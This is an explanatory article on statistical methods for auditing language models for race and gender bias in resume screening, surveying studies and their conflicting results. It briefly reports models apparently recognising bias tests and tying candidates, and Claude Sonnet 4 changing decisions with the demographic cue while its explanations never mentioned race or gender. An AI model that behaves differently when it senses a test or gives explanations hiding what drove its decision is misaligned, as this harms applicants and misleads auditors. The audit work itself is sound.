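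Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of bundle, each with four candidates. In one kind, the candidates had the same profile and differed only in the race their names suggested. In another, they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The other two kinds were disguised, with four profiles of different quality. One of these also varied race, and the other was a placebo, with names from a single group.

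To find out how the models interpreted these bundles, the researchers showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received and asked what the request was for. Some of these questions were multiple choice and others were open-ended.

| What differed within the bundle | Bundles tied | Called a bias test, own words | Called a bias test, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 89% | 100% |
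| Hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Race and quality | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Quality only (placebo) | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models tied the candidates in every set of otherwise identical profiles, including sets that differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not specific to race. Treating identical applications equally is a sensible answer to the question. But the models also described the hobby sets as bias tests, so the experiment can't show whether they tied the candidates because the profiles were the same or because they recognised a test.

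The last column shows that listing an answer as an option can lead models to choose it. The placebo bundles contained no racial comparison, yet the models labeled 74% of them bias tests when that was one of the options, and only 5% when the question was open-ended. The open-ended question is probably the better guide to what the models would detect unprompted, though it still measures what they answer after the ranking rather than what influenced it.

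Finding no bias in the identical bundles would be weak evidence, since every one was a tie. The disguised bundles are more informative because the models ranked the candidates and seldom described the task as a bias test. Across the whole set of disguised bundles, each racial group also appears equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list, so a model that ranked on quality alone would give every group the same average rank.

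### How much the null result rules out

A test that finds no bias may be too weak to detect it. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The analysis can find moderate disparities, but this check doesn't show that it can find one as small as Lukk's.

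The strongest evidence comes from equivalence bounds. An ordinary test asks whether an effect differs from zero, while an equivalence test asks whether it is smaller than some stated size. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects as the limits: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. Their first set of hiring rankings was too small to meet the limit, so they added 600 bundles to the original 150. The combined gap between Black and white applicants was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027. The far end of the 90% interval is

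0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052 places,

which is below 0.067. In the hiring ratings the corresponding figure is 0.084 points, just under the limit of 0.090.

The rating result is evidence that any advantage for Black applicants is under a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but it does not rule out a small one. The estimate is +0.047 in their favour, four of the five models show a gap in the same direction, and the lending ratings show almost the same gap. The advantage may also depend on whether the model uses step-by-step reasoning. Most of the models answered without it, and when the researchers turned it on for two of them, the hiring gap fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

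The ranking result is also narrow. The limit of 0.067 places comes from Lukk's finding about Asian claimants but is applied to Black job applicants, so the study doesn't exclude a penalty of that size for Asian applicants. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively. The researchers disclose that they commissioned the extra hiring bundles after seeing the first results.

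The materials also have limits. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve profiles per field, and they didn't check whether the models connected the names with the intended groups, so some models may not have done so.

It remains unclear why Lukk found a reversal and Vohra and Ravikiran did not. They suggest that part of the difference may come from Lukk's ranking prompt, which didn't allow ties. The ban on ties probably isn't the main reason, because the penalty for Asian claimants in Lukk's data was larger when the stories differed (0.075 places) than when they were identical (0.050), and models rarely tie candidates whose applications differ, even when ties are allowed. The charity appeals could be responsible. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's appeals on their own five models, the ratings again favoured Black claimants and the rankings again put Asian claimants behind, but both intervals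 included zero.

### Changing the wording

A test with a single prompt can mislead if a bias appears under one phrasing and not another. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) used 820 prompt templates, which combined five phrasings, 41 job settings and four statements about the applicant's qualifications. Each prompt gave a model an applicant's name but no resume, and asked it to write an email telling the applicant the outcome of their application. The prompts didn't specify the outcome, and the researchers counted how many emails were acceptances.

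Averaged over the templates, the gap between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points across the five models, all now old. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five. But results varied widely between templates. The table shows acceptance rates from Llama 2 13B for two of the six groups.

| Statement about the applicant | White men | Black women |
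|---|---|---|
| none | 30.6% | 34.8% |
| highly qualified | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| somewhat qualified | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| not qualified | 3.2% | 3.0% |

When the prompt didn't state how qualified the applicant was, Black women were ahead by about 4 points, but when it described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", white men were ahead by the same amount. In another model, Mistral 7B, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was almost 10 points for "somewhat qualified" applicants and less than 1 point for "highly qualified" ones. The model accepted nearly all of the "highly qualified" applicants. A test with only very strong or very weak applicants could have missed the bias.

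These differences come from changing what the prompt says about the applicant, not just its phrasing. An and colleagues don't give separate results for the five phrasings. Vohra and Ravikiran tested phrasing alone, with two rewordings of their hiring instructions. In their first analysis, one rewording appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. The cause was a scheduling error that had put Black names on weaker applications in this part of the experiment. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. A tester who runs only part of an experiment under a new prompt has to check that the groups still have the same base resumes.

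### Adding a company and a higher bar

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger effects by making the prompt more like one an employer might write. They asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using resumes that differed in name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, one of which explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

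With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its public careers page. When the prompt described Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

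Meta's page included phrases about people from varied backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Removing those phrases made little difference. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but adding an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% brought the gap back.

The models' explanations did not reveal this. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 resumes when the demographic cue changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. For one resume, it praised the candidate's transferable skills when the cue indicated a Black woman, but marked the candidate down for a lack of experience at modern technology companies when the cue indicated a white man.

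Karvonen and Marks found further evidence that the models were responding to race and gender by intervening inside four open-weight models. They used a separate set of texts to find the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from white people, and another that distinguished men from women. When they moved each resume's internal representation to the midpoint along those directions, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.

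The gap may have grown partly because Mistral was more selective with the realistic prompt. It accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, and a small bias changes more decisions when more candidates are near the cutoff. In a standard logistic model, the effect of a small bias on the acceptance rate *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.11 at 87% and 0.24 at 40%, so the same bias would widen a 2-point gap to about 4 points. Mistral's gap reached 11 points, so the added context probably did more than move candidates closer to the cutoff.

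These results conflict less with the 2026 null result than they appear to. Vohra and Ravikiran used bare prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple ones. The 2026 test used names alone, without pronouns, and newer models. It may also have included few borderline applicants, even though the models' 56% approval rate for job applicants makes the test look sensitive to bias. The interval for the racial gap is only about 0.4 percentage points either side, whereas 600 independent close calls per group would give an interval of nearly 6 points either side. Most profiles were probably clear acceptances or rejections whatever the name, which would leave the yes-or-no test little chance to detect bias.

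Some evidence suggests that newer models respond less to context. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tried to provoke bias in three current models by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt and adding language about culture fit. The effects of race and gender stayed very small, and a positive control confirmed that the models responded to real differences in quality. This makes a 12-point gap in today's models less likely but doesn't rule it out, because in the 2025 experiments the gap appeared only with some combinations of company, response format and selectivity. A more direct test would run Karvonen and Marks's public prompts on current models with many borderline resumes.

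## When is a score difference more than noise, and what does it do to selection?

After a model has scored every version of every resume, the tester needs to know whether the score differences are larger than chance would produce and whether they would change who gets an interview. A difference can be far too consistent to be due to chance and still change almost no decisions. But even a gap of a point or two can keep many applicants off a short list.

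### Why the pair is the unit of analysis

Two versions of one resume share the same education, jobs and skills, so they usually get similar scores and are not independent observations. The analysis therefore uses the score difference within each pair. The standard error of the average difference, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of base resumes.

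The three invented resumes scored earlier under the names Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington had score differences of +2, −1 and +5. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 3, so the standard error is 3 / √3 ≈ 1.7. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared one column of scores with the other would get a standard error of 12.3, because the resumes range from weak to strong, and would need about 50 times as many resumes to bring it down to 1.7. Even the paired analysis doesn't establish a gap, since 2 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

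Differences between real resumes also affect scores far more than names do. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) had four models judge matched profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, with six names per profile. Differences between profiles accounted for 77% to 100% of the variation in scores. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same paired approach for comparing two models on one set of questions.

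### McNemar's test

For yes-or-no decisions, the usual paired analysis is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, those in which the two names received different decisions. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of these, 953 favouring the White name and 443 the Black name. If the names made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either name, so about 698 would favour the White name, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2 ≈ 19. The observed count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations higher.

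McNemar's test expresses this as a single number. With *b* for the larger count and *c* for the smaller,

χ² = (*b* − *c* − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (953 − 443 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

The 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 186.

The test measures how unevenly the discordant pairs split between the two groups. Another model in the same audit, GPT-oss-120b, had twice as many discordant pairs, but its statistic is only about 0.5 because they split almost evenly, with 1,382 favouring the White name and 1,421 the Black name. This model gave different answers in nearly 12% of the pairs without consistently favouring either group. It may have been responding to individual names, or its answers may vary from one request to the next. Gao and colleagues treated the answers as fixed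 because they set the temperature to 0, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

### How far scores move without a demographic change

The simplest way to measure this variation is to send the identical prompt again. Morla and colleagues sent the same request three times at temperature 0 to a model running on their own equipment and got two different decisions. Repeating a request shows how much of a score difference could come from the model's randomness, but not how the model responds to an edit that shouldn't matter.

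Placebo perturbations, which change a resume's presentation but not its facts, can change how candidates compare. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote resumes for 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations. They then made four new versions of each with the same facts: one wordier, one in paragraphs, one in more polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that software can produce when it extracts text from a file. Six small open models scored every resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job. Depending on the model, the new presentation changed the result of 29% to 46% of these comparisons.

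Some of those changes occurred in comparisons of equally qualified candidates, where a tiny change in either score can create or break a tie. But only about a fifth of the comparisons were of that kind, so some results must also have changed for unequally qualified candidates. These models are much weaker than those an employer could use in late 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to newer ones.

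The baseline for noise should be an edit similar to the one being tested. If the test replaces a name with one from another group, replacing it with a second name from the same group is a better baseline than rewriting the whole resume. The same-group replacement differs from the tested edit only in keeping the group the same, while a rewrite changes far more text.

Random changes in score go in both directions, so they largely cancel out in an average over many resumes, but they still add to measures that ignore direction, such as the share of decisions that change or the distance between a resume's highest and lowest scores. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the range of scores across each profile's six names by the difference between two runs of the same prompt. They got about 2.4, which they interpreted as substantial bias.

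They later showed that six scores would spread out about that much without any bias. Suppose a model's scores follow the same bell curve for every name, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two scores then differ by 4.5 points on average, but the highest and lowest of six differ by an average of 10.1, because six draws give more chances of an extreme value. The second gap is 2.25 times the first whatever the standard deviation. A fair baseline for six names is therefore the range of six runs under one name.

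Another way to check whether a difference is more than noise is to shuffle the group labels. Morla and colleagues randomly reassigned the six labels among each profile's six scores, recalculated the group averages, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the names don't matter, the group averages under the real labels should be no further apart than they usually are under shuffled ones. The labels are shuffled only within each profile, so strong candidates are never compared with weak ones.

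The two methods flagged different combinations of model, field and prompt. In two of the 34 combinations, the scores were spread more widely than repeated runs would explain, but no group scored consistently higher or lower. In four others, all in hiring, repeated runs could explain the spread, but the groups came out in a more consistent order than shuffling would produce. White men's names had the lowest average in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest on a 100-point scale. With only five names per group, a few particular names could be the cause.

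### Clusters of related pairs

Pairs can also be related. Gao and colleagues tested four pairs on each of 6,006 job postings, and a posting with unusual requirements might affect all four in the same way. They therefore used a cluster bootstrap. In each round, they drew 6,006 postings at random, allowing repeats, kept each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

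The clustering made almost no difference. Treating all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places, presumably because each posting's four pairs used separately generated profiles. But the interval reflects only the choice of postings. Every posting used the same lists of names, so the interval doesn't show how much the gap would change with other names.

Repeated answers are a more dangerous kind of cluster. If a tester scores each pair ten times and counts the results as ten pairs, the standard error appears to shrink by a factor of about three, even though the test has no new resumes. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that compares model evaluations and avoids this error by resampling whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language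 models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Resampling works poorly when there are few clusters. Chen and Xiao had thousands of scores but only 17 occupations, so they describe their intervals as exploratory.

### Running many tests

An audit that tested 14 unbiased models at the 5% level would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a gap in any of the 14 models would count as significant only if *p* < 0.0036. Two of the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found significant at 5% don't meet this threshold.

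The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the *p*-values of *m* tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position *k*, that is no greater than 0.05 × *k* / *m*. That result and all those before it count as findings. On average, no more than 5% of the findings should be false, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit with 18 comparisons of resume ratings, used Bonferroni because readers would take each result as a separate claim of bias. That reason is a good one when a result may be used to accuse a product of bias, but Bonferroni will also miss more real gaps.

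The result of either correction depends on which tests are counted. Morla and colleagues report four significant results among 34 tests under Benjamini–Hochberg. Their original plan, which counted some overlapping data twice, would have given six, and a version of the correction that allows for any relationship between the tests gives three. They disclosed that they changed the plan after seeing the double counting. A reader can make this kind of check only if the tester reports every test, including those without significant results.

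### When "not significant" doesn't mean "small"

A test with too few resumes can easily miss a real gap. In simulations by Morla and colleagues, a hiring test with 12 profiles, each run twice per name, detected a penalty only 33% of the time when the penalty was half the standard deviation of the model's random variation. With 24 profiles, the test detected it 66% of the time. They recommend 36 profiles run three times each, which would detect such a penalty nearly every time.

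An equivalence test, like the one Vohra and Ravikiran used, can show that a gap is small, but the result depends heavily on the limit the tester sets for a negligible gap. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment on applicants' opinions, four of five effects counted as negligible with a limit of 0.05, but only two did with a limit of 0.03. For resume scores, a sensible limit depends on how the employer will use the scores.

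### From a score gap to an impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which applies guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, also requires the difference to be statistically significant. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the commission had sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines to the White House for review.

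GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is highly statistically significant but far from this threshold. The model selected about 91% of all applications, which implies rates of roughly 92% for White names and 90% for Black names, and an impact ratio of about 0.98. The relative difference is larger for rejections, since the model rejected Black-named applications about a quarter more often than White-named ones. If it had selected only 7.1% of White-named applicants and 5.0% of Black-named ones, the gap would still be about 2.1 points, but the impact ratio would be 0.70.

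In a small test, a single decision can move the ratio across the 0.8 threshold. Morla and colleagues found a ratio below 0.8 in one of their 34 combinations. Claude Sonnet selected 50.0% of the applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. The test ran 24 profiles twice, so those rates correspond to 24 and 31 acceptances out of 48. One more acceptance for the white men's names would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

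When an employer uses scores to choose a fixed share of applicants, the effect of a gap between groups depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose the employer applies one cutoff to two groups of the same size. Both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is a tenth of a standard deviation below group A's, or 1 point if the standard deviation is 10 points. Rozado found a gender gap of similar size in ratings, 0.09 standard deviations.

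| Share of all applicants selected | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.13% | 0.87% | 0.77 |

The same score gap passes the four-fifths rule when the employer takes the top 10% and fails it when the employer takes the top 1%. A bell curve thins out quickly at its upper end, so slightly lowering one group's scores excludes a larger fraction of those who would have passed a high cutoff than of those who would have passed a low one. An employer with hundreds of applicants for each vacancy would therefore need a scorer with a much smaller gap to pass the rule than an employer who interviews half of its applicants.

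A score gap has no effect on selection if it never moves an applicant across the cutoff. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that most of the models tested shortlisted every candidate, so their decisions could not reveal a disparity. If an employer later ranked those candidates by score, even a small gap could affect who was selected.

### Do common bias metrics predict who is selected?

The calculation above uses only the average gap because it assumes the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether the average gap and other common metrics predict selection when the scores come from real models. They used ten open models, all now old, and resumes for four jobs: software engineer, HR specialist, financial analyst and retail worker. GPT-3.5 wrote six resumes per job, of high, medium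 or low quality. The researchers asked each model whether the candidate suited the job, yes or no, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score.

The researchers then simulated hiring. Each pool had eight candidates, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and the highest-scoring candidates got the places. Over 1,800 rounds, they measured how much more or less often each group was selected than white men. They compared these selection gaps with four bias metrics calculated from the scores. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that a metric predicted the gaps perfectly, and 0 means that it didn't predict them at all. The last column comes from a parallel test in which the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries and territories.

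| Metric | Resumes, all candidates | Resumes, qualified candidates | Essays, all writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence measure how much two groups' score distributions differ. The rank-biserial correlation uses only the order of the scores. Across all pairs of one candidate from each group, it is the share in which the first group's candidate scores higher minus the share in which the second group's candidate does.

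The average score gap predicted differences in selection well for essays but badly for resumes, probably because of how the scores were distributed. Essay grades were spread fairly evenly around the middle. Most resume scores were bunched near the top, and a few very low scores pulled the average down even though those resumes had no chance of being selected.

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
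| Group A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 | 0.785 |
| Group B | 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.60 | 0.863 |

Group B has the higher average score, but an employer with three places would give them all to group A. The group A candidate scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairings and lower in 4, so the rank-biserial correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50, and its positive sign correctly reflects group A's advantage in selection.

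The rank-biserial correlation had an advantage in this study because the simulated employer also selected purely by rank. It weights every part of the ranking equally, so it could miss a bias that affects only the top 1%. The safer conclusion is that testers can infer little about selection from an average gap in resume scores unless they also know how the scores are distributed. A tester who knows how many people the employer will interview can simulate the selection directly instead of choosing a metric.

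### Differences that averages can hide

Averages can also hide changes that affect individual applicants without favouring a group. Nghiem and colleagues looked for such changes in summaries of resumes, which some hiring systems pass to a recruiter or another model. Four models summarised 1,073 synthetic resumes for real job postings under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers ran every prompt twice, which gave almost a million summaries.

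On average, the names made almost no difference. Average summary length varied between groups by less than one word, and average positivity by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nghiem and colleagues then looked at large changes in the fourth sentence of each summary, meaning changes that exceeded 95% of those between two runs with the same name. One of their measures was agency, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the wording presents the applicant as taking the initiative.

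By that definition, about 5% of reruns produce a large change. Changing the name in GPT-4o-mini's prompts caused large changes hardly more often than that. In Gemma 2 9B, changing an Asian man's name to a white woman's caused a large change 9.6% of the time, and the rates for Llama and Qwen were also well above 5%. Gemma's large changes were split almost evenly between the two directions (4.6% and 5.0%), so they nearly cancel out in the average.

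Nghiem and colleagues attribute this instability to the demographic contrast between the names, but the edit itself might also cause it. When Gemma received an identical prompt again, its agency score stayed the same 77% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4o-mini, so almost any edit might change Gemma's wording more than a rerun does. Two names from the same racial group usually caused fewer large changes than names from different groups, but the same-race names also shared a surname, so less of the prompt had changed. Comparing several surnames from one group would help separate the effect of race from that of the edit.

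The size of a change in agency score is also hard to interpret. In one published example, Llama's summary for a chief executive job mentions "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The two sentences scored 0.08 and 0.90 respectively, though many recruiters would probably read them similarly.

To see whether such wording affects decisions, the researchers had two models rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The table shows how often an applicant's ratings, based on Gemma's summaries, differed by at least 2 points across the eight names.

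| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full resume | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Reading only the assessment made large disagreements more than twice as common, but reading the whole summary made them hardly more common than reading the resume did. The risk is therefore greatest for an employer whose system passes on the assessment without the facts behind it. These percentages also include random variation, because the highest and lowest of eight ratings would differ somewhat even if the name stayed the same.

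A test of group averages would have given the opposite impression. When GPT-4o-mini rated full resumes, the groups' average ratings differed significantly, with Black and Hispanic women's names highest and white men's lowest, though group explained only about 0.1% of the variation. When it read only the fourth sentence, the averages no longer differed significantly, even though the ratings had become less stable for individual applicants.

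In 72% to 88% of the cases where the fourth sentence shifted greatly after a name change, it also did so when the prompt was rerun with the same name, so most of the instability was not specific to names. An employer could therefore find most of these applicants by running each resume twice, without guessing anyone's race or gender, and have a person review the resumes with inconsistent results.

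## What have the tests found, and why do they disagree?

Language models favour White applicants in some published tests of resume scoring and Black applicants in others, while still others show no gap. The gender results are just as mixed. Almost all of this work uses American names and jobs. The studies differ not only in the models they test but also in the names, jobs and questions they use. One widely quoted gender result may have come from a programming error.

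### Embedding models that preferred White names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on 554 resumes. They made 80 versions of each resume, each with a different Black or White first name. They compared these versions with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and, for each description, selected the 10% whose embeddings matched it most closely. If the names had no effect, the groups would have roughly equal shares of the selected resumes.

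The researchers ran one significance test for each model in each occupation, or 27 tests for each comparison between groups. The models favored White names in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. In the gender tests, as first published, they favored male names in 14 of the 27 (51.9%) and female names in three (11.1%). The most lopsided result was between Black and White men, with White men's names favored in all 27 tests.

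The published race percentages roughly fit a total of 81 tests, with White names favored in 69, Black names favored in seven and no significant difference in five. They don't fit a total of 27, because each test would then count for 3.7%, and Black names could have been favored in 7.4% or 11.1% of the tests but not 8.6%. Wilson and Caliskan mention results at more than one selection threshold, so the race figures may combine 27 tests at each of three thresholds. White names were favored in most of the tests whether the total is 27 or 81.

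A preference can also be statistically significant but small, so the share of tests that found one doesn't measure how large the preferences were. Each occupation has about 63 job descriptions on average, and the researchers selected at least 160 resumes for each description, so a typical test covers 10,000 selections or more. If those selections were independent, a split of 51% to 49% would count as a significant preference. They are not, because every resume appears under 80 names and can match many job descriptions, so some of the preferences may be less certain than the tests imply.

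In their 2025 summary for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan write that resumes with Black men's names were selected 0% of the time compared with White men's. The 0% is the share of tests in which the models favored Black men's names over White men's, so the models may still have selected some Black men's resumes.

### A reported correction to the gender result

Pin, a company that sells recruiting software, reports that Wilson and Caliskan issued an erratum in August 2026. According to Pin, a bug in the researchers' code had inverted every gender-only result, and the models had favoured female names in 51.9% of the tests and male names in 11.1%. Pin adds that the error did not affect the race results or the comparisons that combine race and gender, and that a team at Salzburg University replicated those.

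Pin's account is second-hand, but the 2024 version of the paper contains evidence for it. When Wilson and Caliskan compared names within one race, Black women's names were favored over Black men's in 18 of 27 tests, and Black men's were favored in four. White women's names were favored over White men's in seven, and White men's in five. The overall gender test used the same names and resumes, so it would be strange for men to come out well ahead in it, though not quite impossible, because pooling the groups changes which resumes fall near the cutoff.

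GritLM's results are also odd. In the original gender-only tests, it was the only model that ever favoured women. Yet when Wilson and Caliskan compared Black women with Black men, GritLM favoured the men more often than either of the other models did. Inverting the gender-only results would remove the contradiction.

The correction would also undo part of the paper's interpretation. Wilson and Caliskan argued that the models treat White and male as the default, and that their preferences don't follow the make-up of real occupations. As evidence, they noted that the models preferred female names for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. If the results were inverted, the models actually preferred male names for these jobs. The evidence for a male default would disappear, and occupational stereotypes would become a more plausible explanation, at least for engineering.

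### Chat models and the advantage for women

Most tests of chat models, which answer written instructions, have found higher scores for women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues (not the team that studied acceptance emails) with about 361,000 fictitious resumes. Leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men when qualifications were identical. The experiment is so large that a gender gap of less than 1% of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, assuming half of the resumes had women's names and the scores were independent. It is therefore better evidence of the direction of these differences than of their practical importance.

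Gaebler and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and found that race and gender had moderate effects on several models' ratings. Kearns, in *How to detect bias in large language models*, describes the result as a reversal of traditional discrimination, since the models rated women and people of colour above White men. This matches the larger experiment's result for women but seems to conflict with its result for Black men.

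The advantage for women also appeared in Japan. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) compared male and female names on identical resumes, with 2,976 pairs across five models. Female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the score differences. Four models showed a significant gap, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Llama 3.3 70B did not. Rozado found that all 22 models tested favored women when required to choose between two candidates.

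The main exception is *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), which tested medium-sized models with 121 requests for each of 332,044 real job postings, just over 40 million in total. It found that "most models favor men, especially for higher-wage roles", as quoted by Pin. The models recommended men more often for male-dominated work such as construction, and women more often for personal care.

### Fourteen models and a change of direction

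In June 2026, Gao and colleagues published a test that gave the same names, jobs and prompt to fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. The jobs were entry-level, with titles such as analyst, coordinator and assistant. The prompt included the company, job title, location and date but did not describe the duties. Each model scored 24,024 pairs to test for racial bias, and thirteen also scored 48,048 pairs to test for gender bias.

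The table gives gaps in the rate of yes answers, in percentage points. A positive number is an advantage for White or male names, and parentheses mark gaps not significant at the 5% level. The yes rate comes from the race test.

| Model | Year | Yes rate | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
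| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
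| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison with the 2023 model.

GPT-3.5 favoured White and male names. No later model significantly favoured either, and most leaned the other way. The largest reversals were in Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured Black names by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.80 points.

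Because the yes rates differ so much, the odds of a yes are a fairer comparison than the gaps in points. With GPT-3.5, a White name raised those odds by about 30%, a gap of 2.12 points. With Llama, whose yes rate was 42%, a Black name raised them by about 13%, a gap of 3.01 points. Measured in odds, GPT-3.5's racial bias was more than twice as strong as Llama's, which was the largest reversal.

GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the applicants were built in the same way. Something else presumably changed between the runs, and the model's race and gender gaps should not be compared until someone finds out what it was.

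Gao and colleagues compared races within each gender, but their race table combines men and women, so the published gaps don't show how each model treats Black men. A model that favoured Black women over White women by 3 points and White men over Black men by 1 point would appear to favour Black applicants by 1 point on average. The pro-Black averages could therefore be compatible with the penalty for Black men in the 361,000-resume experiment. Gao and colleagues have the data to check this, since their gender test includes all four combinations of race and gender.

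### Opposite gaps in different occupations

An average can also combine opposite results from different jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes "Automating inequality?", a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026. The researchers had six models generate 35,280 resumes, 60 per model for each of 98 occupations. They assigned each applicant's gender at random in the prompt, then had models score the resumes.

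The average gender gap in screening was close to zero, but women were disadvantaged in some male-dominated occupations and favored in some female-dominated ones. Bot Mutiny gives the direction of these gaps but not their size, so it is hard to judge how many hiring decisions they would change. The pattern also varied by model, and stating the applicant's gender did not always have the same effect as suggesting it with a name.

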